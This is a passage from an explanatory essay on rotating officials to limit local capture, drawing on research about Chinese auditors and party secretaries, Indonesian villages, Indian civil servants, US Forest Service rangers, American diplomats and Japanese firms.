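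Only a few cities had both native and non-native chief auditors during the period. They supplied 339 of the 2,939 yearly observations, so the estimate depends on a small part of the sample. The data also cannot show whether auditors took bribes or simply felt kindly towards people from home. Either way, it might be enough to have someone else audit the chief auditor's birthplace, because auditors were no more lenient towards neighbouring cities or the rest of their home province.

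### Local leaders who spent more on schools

Persson and Zhuravskaya (2010), in *Elite Capture in the Absence of Democracy*, studied more powerful officials, the party secretaries who ran 30 Chinese provinces between 1980 and 2005. They counted a secretary as local if he had risen from low to high office within the province, wherever he was born. To rise that way, he needed the support of local officials and managers of state companies, who would expect favours in return.

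Beijing may choose outsiders for provinces where local networks are especially strong, so simply comparing provinces run by locals with those run by outsiders could again mislead. Persson and Zhuravskaya instead used changes of national leader. A new general secretary of the Party likes to appoint people he knows, and in provinces where he once worked, these are more often locals. He also tends to wait until the sitting provincial secretary's five-year term ends, so the timing depends partly on appointments made before he took power.

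By this method, local secretaries devoted 4.5 percentage points more of the budget to education, health, culture and science, which on average received about a quarter of the budget. Their provinces had 11 percent more primary school teachers but lower construction output. Local secretaries also collected much less in the fees and levies that provinces charged businesses outside the official budget.

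Knowledge of the province does not seem to explain these differences, because outsiders did not come to resemble locals as they gained experience in the post. In an *Online Appendix* (2014), Persson and Zhuravskaya offer a model based on promotion. A secretary divides a budget of 1 between construction (*c*), social spending (*s*) and money diverted to private use (*e*), so that *c* + *s* + *e* = 1. Construction raises growth during his term, while schools pay off only later. Beijing promotes him if growth during the term beats a target. An outsider therefore maximises

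(chance of beating the target) × (value of promotion) + *g*(*e*₁)

where *g*(*e*₁) is his benefit from the money he takes for himself. Social spending does nothing for either term, so in the model he spends nothing on it.

A local secretary also cares about the elites who helped him rise. Their welfare is

*g*(*e*₂) + *θ* × (welfare of the public)

where *e*₂ is the money he diverts to them and *θ* measures how far they want what the public wants. If *θ* is 0, they care only about their own gains, and the secretary's local ties simply mean that more people share in the diverted money. If *θ* is close to 1, they also want better schools and clinics, and the public may gain more from these than it loses to the elites.

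Real outsiders do spend money on schools, but the model explains why they might spend too little. It also fits a finding in the study's published version, *The limits of career concerns in federalism* (2016), that local secretaries were less likely to be promoted, because Beijing rewarded investment in infrastructure.

It is uncertain how much more local secretaries spent on social services, although the evidence that they spent more is better. A simple comparison gives a difference in social spending of 1 percentage point instead of 4.5, and the method based on changes of national leader relies on variation within only eight provinces. When Persson and Zhuravskaya allowed each province its own trend over time, the estimate for social spending rose to 7 points but became much less precise, and the effects on teachers, fees and construction were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

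### Outsiders and anticorruption campaigns

If officials from elsewhere are free of local ties, provinces with more of them should punish more corruption. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* tests this with data on 31 provinces from 1998 to 2013. The study covers each province's standing committee, which contains its 10 to 15 most powerful officials, and defines outsiders as members who had spent more of their careers outside the province than in it. The average share of outsiders across provinces reached 50 percent in 2011. Individual provinces' averages over the whole period ranged from around 20 percent in Shanghai and Liaoning to 62 percent in Hainan.

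The share of outsiders had no significant effect on how many senior officials the Party disciplined or prosecutors investigated. Signals from Beijing had more influence. The Party's central discipline commission issues a communiqué near the start of each year, and the study uses its length as a rough measure of how much the leadership cared about corruption. An increase from the average of 3,156 words to the maximum of 4,468 was associated with 0.39 more senior officials disciplined per 10,000 public employees. However, because there was only one communiqué a year, any other nationwide change in the same years could have produced this pattern.

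Outsiders may still have affected corruption itself, despite this result. The number of cases depends on both how many officials break the rules and how hard anyone tries to catch them. If outsiders deterred some corruption and pursued the rest harder, the two effects could cancel out.

The authorities may also send outsiders where corruption is worst. *Campaign-Style Personnel Management*, a study of party secretaries in 287 Chinese cities from 2013 to 2020, found that provincial leaders commonly appointed officials with local ties, but tended to choose outsiders for cities whose former leaders had recently faced prosecution for corruption. Provincial leaders evidently think outsiders are useful there. Simple comparisons with local appointees are therefore unfair to outsiders, who tend to get the more troubled cities.

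### Why local ties help in one job and harm in another

The Chinese findings look contradictory partly because the officials had different jobs and different local ties. An auditor is supposed to find fault with local officials, so any favour he does them defeats the purpose of the audit. A party secretary has to decide what a province needs, and the people who want favours from him may also want something that would benefit the province, such as a hospital. Chu and colleagues looked at where auditors were born. Persson and Zhuravskaya looked at where secretaries had made their careers, and found that being born or educated in a province did not have the same effects as having made a career there.

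Local capture also does not always harm the public. A secretary who builds schools to please local elites when Beijing wants faster growth is serving local people instead of Beijing. Residents may still be better off, because they cannot vote to change Beijing's priorities. This is less likely where corrupt politicians have the most influence over officials, as in the Indian states where home officers did worst.

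If provincial leaders have little control over anticorruption work, the finding that outsiders had no significant effect on enforcement is compatible with the studies of auditors and party secretaries. Beijing sets the pace of prosecutions, so replacing a local leader with an outsider may change a province's budget without changing how many officials it punishes. Auditors have more freedom over what they report, except when a stronger department is watching.

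The case for keeping officials away from home is therefore strongest for those who check on others, such as auditors and inspectors, and weaker for those who decide what a place needs, especially if the central government judges them by a narrow target such as growth.

### Replacing the staff as well as the leader

In the Qing county office, clerks and runners could wait for each magistrate to leave. *It Takes a Village Election* (Bazzi, Hilmy and colleagues, 2026) studied Indonesian villages, where a new leader has more power over the staff than a magistrate had. Villagers elect a head for six years, and the head appoints a secretary and three other senior officials. The researchers surveyed villages in 2022 and focused on 512 where the incumbent had stood for re-election. They compared villages where the incumbent narrowly lost with those where the incumbent narrowly won, since chance largely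 decides very close elections.

Where the incumbent head narrowly won, 33 percent of staff had taken up their posts since the election. A narrow defeat raised this share by 18 percentage points and cut by 17 points the share of staff with a parent who had served in the village government. Most of the staff had permanent posts, but new heads could move them to other jobs or encourage them to step down.

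Staff who kept their jobs also began talking to villagers more often. They may have wanted to prove themselves to the new head, or the head may have kept the best of them. In villages with poor roads, staff under a new head were more likely to report complaints about roads, and the village government was more likely to act on them.

Public services improved by half a standard deviation, a large effect that came mainly from better rubbish collection and street lighting. The gains were larger where the election was several years earlier, so new leaders seem to need time. Villagers noticed the better services but did not report more trust in their government or satisfaction with it.

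The improvement appeared only in villages where the head employed no relatives. This suggests that breaking up family networks mattered, but the evidence is weak because a change of head itself affects whether the head has relatives on the staff. New staff are not always better, and Bazzi and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research on Brazil, where replacing officials after elections harmed schools.

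An election also differs from rotation because a new village head has just won the support of local voters and may need it again in six years, while an official sent from the capital has no such reason to listen to them. The Indonesian results therefore suggest how a newcomer can overcome an entrenched staff, but not that any newcomer would.

### Transfers as a weapon

Officers of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS) move often, with a median posting of 14 months. The median officer works in 13 departments over a career. One officer who joined the Bihar service in 1992 held 11 job titles in 28 years. He ran district administrations, managed the state's milk cooperative, worked in the state finance department and served at the Indian embassy in Washington.

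Such moves give officers wide experience, but they also let politicians punish them. Promotion depends mainly on seniority, and officers normally stay with one state for life. A state's politicians therefore have limited power to speed up an obedient officer's promotion or get rid of a difficult one, but they can move officers between important posts and minor ones.

Suppose an officer refuses to give a contract to a minister's friend. The minister can have the officer transferred without proving misconduct, because a transfer is not officially a punishment. The officer loses an important job and may have to move house, and a more compliant successor gives the friend the contract. Other officers see this, and the next one may give in without being transferred. Counting transfers therefore understates the threat's influence.

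It is hard to tell whether a single transfer is political or routine. Lakshmi Iyer and Anandi Mani's *Traveling Agents* (2012) looked for a pattern across transfers and found that they rose when a state got a new chief minister, the head of its government. Some of these moves may have been reasonable, since a new government needs officers who can carry out its policies. But Iyer and Mani also found that officers could get good posts either through skill or by belonging to a caste that supported the ruling party.

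This helps explain why home officers scored worst on resisting political pressure. They may know the politicians personally or have family who depend on them. Politicians can also misuse suspension. Xu and colleagues warn that home officers are more likely to have local political affiliations, which could make them targets when a rival party takes power. Some officers in their data may therefore have been suspended because they had political enemies rather than because they were corrupt.

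Chinese leaders also use personnel changes to serve their own political interests. Persson and Zhuravskaya could use changes of general secretary as a natural experiment only because each new leader wanted his own allies in the provinces. Anticorruption campaigns let a general secretary remove opponents and create vacancies for supporters, according to *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement*. Outsiders appointed this way may have no local ties but still depend on one faction in Beijing.

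Frequent transfers can replace one kind of capture with another. An Indian officer who is transferred every 14 months has little time to get close to local landowners or contractors, but has strong reason to please the state politicians who choose the next post. If those politicians are allied with the contractors, the transfers help the contractors.

A guaranteed minimum term would protect honest officers from this pressure, but it would also protect captured ones until the term ended. Moving officers on a published schedule and choosing their next posts by lot would leave politicians less to bargain with. However, a government could then no longer match officers to posts or quickly move someone who was doing badly, unless it kept a separate procedure that required evidence.

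Some IAS officers can escape state politics for a time by working for the central government in Delhi, which selects them after reviewing their performance. In the more corrupt states, home officers were less likely to make this move. Some may have failed the review, and others may have preferred to stay where they had connections.

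## Ranger transfers in the United States Forest Service

Transfers were an ordinary part of a career in the US Forest Service, the federal agency that manages the national forests, whereas Indian state politicians use them to punish officers who refuse favours. Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) treats transfers as one reason why rangers followed national policy despite many local pressures to depart from it.

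Each ranger ran one district of a national forest, where he dealt with logging, grazing, campers and fires. He had wide discretion and usually worked a long way from his superiors. The ranchers and loggers he regulated were often his neighbours, and they saw him far more often than his supervisor did.

### Five districts

Kaufman, a political scientist, studied five rangers in different parts of the country. The first part of his book describes the forces that should have fragmented the Service. *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a summary of the book by the podcast Talking About Organizations, mentions poor communication with the field, constant contact with firms that wanted the forest's resources, and the rangers' own preferences. Danks (2002), in *Forest bureaucracies*, a set of university lecture notes, adds the agency's size, the habits of small groups that work face to face,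 and nature, since headquarters can't write an order for every storm.

Kaufman did find disobedience. Brown and Harris (1992) recount in *The United States Forest Service* that rangers effectively blocked three national policies, on the control of private forestry, controlled burning and the purchase of land. The rangers resisted partly because the policies conflicted with their own values, which moving to another district would not have changed.

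### Manuals, diaries and moves

Kaufman's chapter on detecting and discouraging disobedience covers reports, official diaries, inspections, appeals by the public and the movement of personnel, according to the table of contents at Schweitzer Online. Another chapter describes how the Service made rangers want to comply by selecting men who would fit, training them and building their attachment to the agency.

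Suppose a ranger wants to let a friendly rancher graze fifty more cattle than the rules allow. The manual says what he may approve, so he can't easily plead ignorance. (The manual was so long that Hendee (1962) condensed it and the handbook into a separate book for employees, *Organization and Management in the Forest Service*.) He has to keep a diary of his work, so he must omit or disguise the favour. An inspector may compare his reports with the state of the grass, and a rival rancher can appeal to his superiors. Even if nobody detects the favour, he will probably be transferred before long, and his successor will find fifty extra cattle without a permit.

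A ranger's superiors were hard to fool because most of them had held similar jobs themselves. The Service hired mainly foresters and promoted from within.

Transfers cut a ranger's local ties and also made the Service the one community that lasted. A ranger who changed towns every few years kept meeting people who followed the same manual, knew the same supervisors and had also had to move. Forest History Society (2018) compares the moves with those of the military and describes families adjusting to a new place and a new boss each time. Marian Leisz, a forester's wife, found that other Forest Service wives made this easier. But another account describes the ranger's wife as "a queen bee" who expected the other women at the station to follow her orders.

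After ten years of transfers, many of a ranger's oldest friends would be in the Service, along with the people who decided his next job. Danks concludes that transfers created a community within the Service that excluded everyone else. A Qing magistrate also left his friends behind, but the clerks in his new county had interests of their own. The Forest Service moved other staff as well as rangers, so a new ranger probably depended less on subordinates who had been there for decades.

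Research from 1970, which Brown and Harris cite, found that employees' outlook grew closer to the agency's the longer they served, and that length of service mattered more than promotion. The finding fits Kaufman's account of loyalty, but it doesn't isolate the effect of transfers. People who disliked the Service may also have left early.

Danks's notes on the book include two figures for how often rangers moved. One is "4 places in five yrs!", or 15 months per place. The other is a succession of five district rangers, plus acting ones, in seven years, or less than a year and a half per ranger. Both are close to the 14-month median posting in the Indian Administrative Service. Danks does not say whether both figures come from Kaufman, and the exclamation mark suggests that the first was unusual. The Forest History Society's "every few years" is probably closer to the norm.

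Kaufman's rangers worked under all these controls at once, so his study can't show how much the transfers contributed. Measuring that would require comparing similar districts whose rangers had stayed for different lengths of time, or similar agencies with and without transfers.

### Officers who thought alike

Kaufman also warned in the book that the Service's success in building internal agreement might make it hard for the agency to adapt to change. When the Service invited him to give an update in the early 1990s, he repeated the warning more bluntly. Iverson (2017), in *Kaufman's Paradox*, quotes him as saying that the better the agency became at "mental manipulation", the more uncertain its future grew. Kaufman had expected the book to outrage the Service, but the Service had enjoyed the praise and overlooked the warning. Iverson, who spent 29 years as an economist in the Service and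 helped lead a group of dissident employees, says the agency buried the update too.

Some survey evidence supports Kaufman's worry. A 1981 survey led by Ben Twight covered 400 district rangers and 57 forest supervisors, who oversee the rangers. Twight and his colleagues concluded that rangers' attitudes were close to those of the people who used the forests' resources and strongly at odds with those of environmental groups. They blamed recruitment from one profession, promotion from within and regular transfers, and thought dissent was unlikely.

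Brown and Harris asked 246 rangers and 70 supervisors 13 of the same questions in 1990. The table shows average answers to five of them, on a scale from 1 (favourable) to 5 (unfavourable).

| Proposal for the national forests | Rangers, 1981 | Rangers, 1990 | Supervisors, 1981 | Supervisors, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce more wood | 2.35 | 3.91 | 2.21 | 3.99 |
| Use herbicides on brush | 1.96 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 3.40 |
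| Develop livestock forage | 2.23 | 3.06 | 2.11 | 3.01 |
| Develop energy and minerals | 2.08 | 2.84 | 1.96 | 2.74 |
| Develop land for recreation | 2.13 | 1.77 | 1.81 | 1.60 |

Twight's prediction failed within a decade. Rangers went from favouring more wood production to opposing it, and on a separate seven-point scale they moved from leaning towards economic growth to leaning towards environmental protection. Rangers and supervisors did not differ significantly on any question in either year, so the two ranks had changed their minds together. But averages can hide disagreement within a rank, and the samples of supervisors were small enough to miss modest differences.

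The rangers surveyed in 1990 had more experience on average than those surveyed in 1981 (20.5 years against 18.6), so an influx of novices can't explain the change. But they belonged to a later generation, having typically joined in about 1970 rather than the early 1960s. During the 1980s the environmental movement also grew stronger, and a court required the Service to diversify its workforce.

The Service was still transferring rangers long after this, so transfers alone did not determine its officers' views. The transfers probably spread whatever outlook recruits already shared, and for decades nearly all recruits were foresters. Rewards may have mattered too. Officers surveyed in 1989 thought the Service rewarded loyalty, meeting targets and promoting its image most, and concern for healthy ecosystems much less.

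The 1981 results also show that transfers between districts cannot correct a bias that all the districts share. A transfer separated a ranger from one logging company, but the next district might have another that wanted the same thing. Iverson suggests that the Service may have been captured by the interests it believed it had shut out. A more innocent explanation for the bias is that timber had been the agency's main business since the Second World War, so a ranger who favoured it was doing what the agency wanted.

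### Short-timers

Because rangers moved so often, people who lived near the forests called them "short-timers" who were not worth investing in, according to Danks. The 1960 book had already recorded the same complaint. A rancher, for example, has little reason to spend a year working out a grazing plan with a ranger who will leave before it starts. Rangers also lacked local knowledge, as any newcomer does, and a sense of place, which Danks describes as the one thing a diverse community has in common.

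*Reflections from USDA Forest Service Employees on Institutional Constraints* (Davenport, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) found that building relationships with communities depended largely on individual supervisors and staff, although foresters had recognised its importance since the early 1980s. The Smokey Wire's *USFS and Small, Forest-Based Communities* (2021) summarises a study based on interviews with 158 residents and agency staff about ten communities in Washington, Oregon and California. Most residents were dissatisfied with how the agency engaged with them. Interviewees mainly blamed the loss of staff, followed by turnover and long commutes. They thought people left partly for promotion, but also because of poor housing and a lack of jobs for spouses. Planned transfers would have protected the Service from local capture better than much of this turnover did.

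In a comment on the study, a former employee recalls colleagues discussing whether to keep one sociable generalist in each town long term. The drawback was that this person might become loyal to the town instead of the agency. The commenter thinks the "move to move up" culture was meant to prevent this.

### Organization or politics?

Fleischman (2017), in *Questioning Kaufman*, argues that the Service's methods worked in the 1950s because of the politics around it. The paper's evidence is that today's Forest Service and India's forest departments have structures similar to the one Kaufman described but get poorer results. The political context includes how far the public agrees on an agency's goals and how much corruption there is. Coalitions of interest groups, legislators and local people also influence how an agency's staff carry out policy, so they can change what happens in a forest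 without changing the law or the agency's formal structure.

*Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later* (Tipple and Wellman, 1991) describes how environmental laws and public involvement opened up the Forest Service, which had been a relatively closed system. Rangers in the 1950s answered to fewer outsiders, and those outsiders disagreed less about what a forest was for.

The Indian evidence is more mixed. Fleischman (2016), in *Understanding India's forest bureaucracy*, traces many failures to outside direction, or to institutions that foresters developed themselves but that suited their problems poorly. But good work seemed to come from foresters' desire to prove their professional competence, and Kaufman saw something similar in his rangers. Politics can also change the effect of transfers. In India's administrative service, for example, transfers can leave officers dependent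 on state politicians.

Two cases are too few to show how much is due to politics. Today's Forest Service has a harder job than it had in the 1950s. Fleischman accepts that the structures also differ somewhat, but he attributes those differences to politics too.

In *Let's Look Again*, Kaufman (2017) replied that he had set out only to describe how policy became action in the field. He apologised for not making this clearer but denied ignoring politics. He cited his account of how Gifford Pinchot, the Service's first chief, manoeuvred to place it in the Department of Agriculture because the logging industry had much more influence at the Department of the Interior. He also pointed to his warning about adapting to change, which he thought events had justified.

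His defence of the book's aim is fair, but the Pinchot example supports Fleischman's argument. If it mattered so much which department the Service belonged to, diaries and transfers were only part of what kept loggers from gaining influence over it. A government that copied those methods without similar political protection would have little reason to expect the same results.

### Transfers today

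Rangers still move often, largely because that is how they get promoted. IFMAT, a team that assesses forestry on tribal lands, reports that tribes working with the Forest Service have to keep training new district rangers, since joint projects can last for years or decades. In a typical move, described in a staff bulletin from the U.S. Forest Service (2024), a district ranger in one region accepted a job as deputy supervisor of a forest in another.

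Since 2025 many officers have left the agency altogether. The workforce has fallen by 16 percent under the second Trump administration, from more than 39,000 to 33,000, according to ABC News' *Agriculture secretary says agency is "full-bore ahead" on Forest Service reorganization* (2026). Aspen Journalism reported that five senior land managers left Colorado's White River National Forest within about nine months of 2025. One of them, the ranger for the Aspen area, took a job with the local county, whereas the transfers Kaufman described were meant to attach rangers to the Service rather than to a place. Aspen Journalism also reported that none of the forest's new leaders were trained by their predecessors, because the posts had been vacant for months or years.

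The government also wants to move the headquarters from Washington to Salt Lake City and replace the nine regional foresters with 15 state directors. *Chief Tom Schultz details, defends largest Forest Service reorganization in a century* (Koshmrl, 2026) reports that about 300 people applied for those 15 jobs. Republican lawmakers say the plan will give officials more local input, but the Forest Service that Kaufman studied treated such input partly as a danger. Promotion from within is weakening too. E&E News' *Political hires break with tradition at the Forest Service* describes outsiders in senior posts, including the chief, Tom Schultz, a former timber company vice president.

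With moves on this scale, the agency may lose the loyalty that transfers once built, because people can refuse to go. At two other Agriculture Department offices that had relocated earlier, employees' average length of service fell from about 17 years in 2018 to between 8 and 10 in 2021, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *What gets lost in the move*.

On October 13, 2026, a federal judge halted the reorganization while a lawsuit continues, finding that the government had "almost certainly" broken restrictions Congress had placed on its spending. The government has appealed, and Congress may choose not to extend those restrictions (Thurgood, 2026, *A federal judge blocks sweeping changes to the Forest Service*).

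## Diplomatic postings and the loss of regional expertise

The Forest Service moved its rangers partly to stop them growing too close to the people they regulated. Foreign ministries move diplomats for a similar reason, but a diplomat is also supposed to get close to people in the host country. Charles Ray, a former US ambassador to Cambodia, played golf with the prime minister, Hun Sen, almost every week. Ray (2025) recalls that they rarely talked business and instead taught each other their native languages, using Vietnamese, which both spoke. The embassy usually worked through professional contacts, but exchanging diplomatic notes could be too slow for urgent problems, such as the sexual exploitation of Cambodian children by foreigners, including Americans, at the time. An ambassador who turned down an invitation to play would be neglecting his job, although a nuclear inspector who played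 weekly golf with the manager of a power plant would worry his superiors.

### The posting cycle

American diplomats belong to the Foreign Service, a career corps whose members work for several government agencies. At the State Department, tours generally last two years for entry-level officers and two or three for mid-career officers, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2016). Tours in the Foreign Commercial Service, which promotes American exports, last three years. Staff at USAID, then the foreign aid agency, typically spent four years at a post, in two jobs of two years each.

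Officers bid for their next post from a list of vacancies. Bidding is especially hard for couples in which both partners work in the Service, because their tours may end at different times. New officers have less choice. Under the Foreign Commercial Service's *Assignments and Tours of Duty*, the director general chooses every new officer's first post and can also send experienced officers to any post they are qualified for.

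American law is stricter about diplomats who stay at home than about those who stay abroad. The U.S. Code limits continuous service in the United States to eight years unless the secretary of state approves an extension, and in 2008 the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* set a limit of five years. The secretary should also bring officers home at least once every 15 years, as far as the Foreign Service's needs allow. That was still the law in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Service in United States and Abroad*. An officer on three-year tours could therefore serve in five foreign posts in a row.

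Short tours limit an officer's time in one country but not in one region, since someone leaving Cairo can go on to Amman and then Riyadh. Under one set of American assignment rules, employees normally moved to another country after two tours in the same one, and language skills were not an acceptable reason to keep anyone in a region for more than eight years.

The State Department has also had something like a rule of avoidance. For security reasons, it has kept some officers out of countries where they have close relatives or other ties. In The Foreign Service Journal (2024), Matthew Asada describes a decade-long campaign to reform these restrictions, which can exclude officers who grew up speaking the local language.

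### Clientitis

Clientitis, or localitis, is the charge that a diplomat has begun to treat the host government as a client and to argue its case at home. The State Department warns new ambassadors about this form of local capture, and short tours are partly meant to avoid it.

The best-known targets of the charge are the Arabists, the department's Arabic-speaking Middle East specialists. Arabic takes a long time to learn but is useful in many countries, so an officer who had learned it could spend a whole career in the region. Kramer's *Endangered Species* draws on the journalist Robert Kaplan's interviews with Arabists, who made clear that they thought American support for the creation of Israel was a tragic mistake.

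A diplomat's objection to a policy is weak evidence of capture, because diplomats ought to object when they expect it to harm American interests. In *American Arabists in the Cold War Middle East, 1946–75*, the historian Thomas considers the Arabists realistic about American interests and finds that outside political concerns often overrode their advice.

Kramer also cites a more serious charge by Phillip Baram, who argued that before Israel's creation the Arabists wrongly led Arabs to believe that the United States had no interest in Zionism's success. If so, they misrepresented their own government, which is a failure whether or not its policy was right. But Baram thought they had also deceived themselves, so they may have acted out of wishful thinking rather than loyalty to their hosts.

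Diplomats can reply that reporting the host's view accurately is their job. Suppose a king tells the American ambassador that he will close a US base if Washington sells arms to his neighbour. An impatient reader may mistake a cable explaining why he means it for a plea on his behalf. The ambassador should be just as quick to report signs that the king is bluffing, but Washington can't easily tell whether that would happen. Anthony Lake, a diplomat who later became President Clinton's national security adviser, accepted that clientitis was a danger but warned that reflexive accusations of it could deter officers from sending accurate analysis.

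Most of the evidence for clientitis is anecdotal. A better test would compare diplomats' predictions about a host government with what it later did, much as Hertzberg and colleagues compared loan officers' ratings with defaults. Errors that became more flattering to the host the longer a diplomat stayed would be a sign of capture. This comparison is hard to make while the cables are secret.

*Delegated Diplomacy* (Malis 2021) studies American ambassadors' influence through military disputes and exports, which are easier to count than clientitis. But a dispute can end because the ambassador found a fair settlement or because Washington gave the host what it wanted, so these outcomes alone cannot reveal clientitis.

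Some sympathy for the host country may even be useful. David Lindsey's book, also called *Delegated Diplomacy*, argues that ambassadors still matter and examines how they establish trust, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. Host officials have little reason to trust an ambassador who plainly dislikes them. A government that recalls every sympathetic officer may therefore make its assurances less credible.

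### Kissinger's Global Outlook Program

Henry Kissinger, who became secretary of state in 1973, tried to break up regional specialisation. His Global Outlook Program (GLOP), which began under President Nixon, transferred officers to regions outside their specialty. According to a 2006 column in The Foreign Service Journal, it was meant to move everyone infected with "localitis", which the columnist says others might call "expertise", and to stimulate fresh thinking.

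Kissinger also wanted more control over who went where. In May 1975, Carol Laise, the director general of the Foreign Service, sent him an analysis of the problem. Her *Action Memorandum From the Director General of the Foreign Service* described a formal and an informal system for filling posts. Ambassadors and the department's bureaus, many of which cover a region, could veto assignments at even the lowest levels. Officers negotiated their own postings and turned down those they thought unsuitable. Laise proposed a series of panels whose decisions officers could not refuse, with vetoes only for the most senior posts.

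Kissinger discussed the plan with her and other officials soon afterwards. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he agreed that bureaus must not have a veto and complained that too many ambassadors considered themselves "autonomous barons". He also asked which reforms he could make within six months that his successors would not ignore or reverse. On June 27 he announced a centrally directed assignment process.

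The two documents suggest another reason to move specialists, though neither mentions GLOP. An officer who hopes to spend his career in the Middle East depends on that region's bureau for his next post. Sending him to Latin America weakens his ties to the bureau as well as to Arab governments, and gives the secretary more influence over him.

According to the 2006 column, GLOP destroyed much of the department's knowledge of the Middle East, as many Arabists left for better-paid work rather than spend a couple of tours elsewhere. The column gives no figures, and its author was arguing against a later reorganisation under Condoleezza Rice, so the loss may be exaggerated. But the account is plausible, because the specialists with the most valuable skills could leave most easily. Oil prices had just risen sharply, so Arabic speakers probably had good offers.

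GLOP could also turn a newcomer into a specialist. Allen Keiswetter had studied European affairs and was working on NATO when the programme sent him to Beirut in the mid-1970s. He went on to Baghdad, Khartoum, Sanaa and Riyadh, and was a deputy assistant secretary for the Near East by 2001 (Keiswetter, 2018, *Foreign Affairs Oral History Project*). He worked on NATO again for only three of those years. The programme had broadened his outlook, but he then stayed in his new region for most of his career, as the Arabists had done.

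The programme did not last, and the 2006 columnist expected only readers with "longer memories" to recall it, but the pressure to change regions continued. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office) examined why the department was short of language skills. One reason it gave was a perception among staff that spending too long in one region could hurt their chances of promotion, which discouraged them from bidding for posts where they could have kept up a language.

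### Officers who lack the language

The State Department decides which overseas posts require a foreign language and how well the officer must know it. GAO has repeatedly counted how many officers in these posts do not meet the requirement.

| Date | Officers below the required level | Places with larger gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 29% | Sanaa, Yemen: 60% |
| October 2008 | 31% | Afghanistan: 73%; Iraq: 57% |
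| September 2016 | 23% | Near East: 37% |

The 2016 figures, now ten years old, come from GAO's *Foreign Language Proficiency Has Improved, but Efforts to Reduce Gaps Need Evaluation* (2017) and show an improvement on 2008. An officer who falls short may still speak some of the language. In the 2008 count, GAO required officers to pass in both speaking and reading, so someone who could hold a meeting in Arabic but struggled with a newspaper would have failed.

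Rotation is only part of the explanation. Some posts are dangerous or unpleasant, and the State Department may have to accept whoever is willing to go. Government Executive's *GAO says State Department needs to revisit hardship pay* (2009) reports that the department had raised danger and hardship pay to attract more people but had not assessed whether the increases helped fill these posts.

New officers also have to pass a language test to keep their careers. They start on five-year appointments. Under 2022 rules, the State Department does not automatically offer them more training if they haven't reached the required level after their first course, and passing is ultimately their own responsibility. Two two-year tours take up four of the five years, which leaves little time for another course.

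### Two years of Arabic for two years in Khartoum

Keiswetter's career shows how the value of language training depends on where an official is sent after the first posting. He studied Arabic from 1979 to 1981, first in Washington and then in Tunis. He then spent two years in Khartoum, as long as he had spent in training. If the department had next sent him to South America, it would have gained nothing more from his Arabic. Instead, he spent three years in Sanaa and three in Riyadh.

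If training takes *T* years and an officer then spends *S* years in posts that use the language, the department must employ an average of 1 + *T*/*S* officers for each post it keeps filled. The table applies this to two years of Arabic training.

| Posts after training | Years in post | Officers employed per filled post |
|---|---|---|
| A single one-year tour | 1 | 3 |
| Khartoum only | 2 | 2 |
| Khartoum and Sanaa | 5 | 1.4 |
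| Khartoum, Sanaa and Riyadh | 8 | 1.25 |

The first row is relevant to Iraq, where American diplomats typically served for one year. To keep one newly trained Arabic speaker in a Baghdad job, the department would have needed two more officers in language training, so it is not surprising that more than half of the officers there fell short of the language requirements in 2008. Shorter tours make it easier to find volunteers for a dangerous place, but harder to justify teaching each volunteer the language. The calculation leaves out the cost of teachers and any language skills officers lose between postings.

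An officer also has to learn about the country itself, which uses up part of a short tour.

Moving specialists between countries in the same region is a reasonable compromise, because it breaks their ties to one government while letting them keep using the language. But, as with the forest rangers, it can't correct a bias that officers would pick up anywhere in the region. If Arabists were too sympathetic to Arab views of Israel, a transfer from Cairo to Amman would have changed little.

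### Who remembers

Locally employed staff hold much of an embassy's institutional memory. Most are citizens of the host country. They interpret, arrange meetings, handle visa paperwork and advise the diplomats on local politics, and they can stay for decades while American diplomats come and go. The Foreign Service Journal (2018) devoted much of an issue to their views, including an article called "What Local Staff Want You to Know".

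A new political officer who wants to meet an opposition leader will probably ask a local colleague whom to call, much as a new Qing magistrate had to ask his clerks. However, local staff have less power than the clerks had. American officers leave at different times, so some of them can usually brief a newcomer. Embassies also keep secret work away from local staff, because the host government can put pressure on employees whose families live under its laws. As a result, the people who stay longest cannot read some of the most important files.

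In Washington, desk officers follow one country or a small group of countries. A good desk officer can tell new ambassadors what their predecessor promised. But many desk officers are diplomats between foreign postings, so they soon move on too. Civil servants who work only in Washington can stay much longer. In a 1975 analysis, Laise distinguished "mobile people and continuity people" and said the department needed both.

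Other countries have questioned whether to keep moving generalists from region to region. CIPS's *Competitive Expertise and Future Diplomacy* (2022) found that several of the foreign ministries it examined were asking whether generalist diplomats were still adequate. Countries now compete more, even with their allies, and need specialised knowledge and networks to do so.

The 2006 columnist argued that the State Department should choose officers to specialize in particular regions a generation in advance, and protect and reward them even if those regions turned out to matter less than expected. This would make it safer for officers to spend years learning a difficult language, but it would also recreate the kind of regional career that Kissinger had tried to end.

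## Job rotation in Japanese firms

Kissinger's transfers weakened diplomats' ties to the State Department's own bureaus as well as to foreign governments. Large Japanese companies also move staff partly to weaken internal ties. When they transfer a salesman to the production department, they usually want to train him, find out what else he can do, or get him to think about the whole firm. They worry less often that his customers have won him over.

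### Who moves and who decides

Large Japanese companies traditionally hire people straight from university for a career rather than a particular job, and then decide what each will do. Sobue (2019), in *Employee Relocation Systems from the Standpoint of Diversity Management*, traces this to the rapid growth that began in the mid-1950s. Firms were opening new sites and needed people who would go anywhere. Because they could hardly dismiss anyone, they also moved surplus staff to offices that needed them. Employees accepted this in return for a secure job.

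Personnel departments have the most say over new graduates and managers, according to *Allocation and Transfer in Japan* (Maeura, 2018). For other permanent employees, the department that does the work has more influence. After some years people tend to move only within their specialism, though a promotion may take them out of it.

In 2016 the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT) surveyed firms with at least 300 employees about transfers that involve moving house. Of the 1,852 that replied, a third said nearly all career-track staff had to be ready to move. Among firms with 1,000 or more employees, half said so. Postings within Japan most often lasted about three years, and in four out of five firms that used transfers, the company largely made the decision. But far fewer employees actually moved. Firms most often estimated that about a tenth of men on the nationwide career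 track had ever relocated, and half the firms said hardly any women had.

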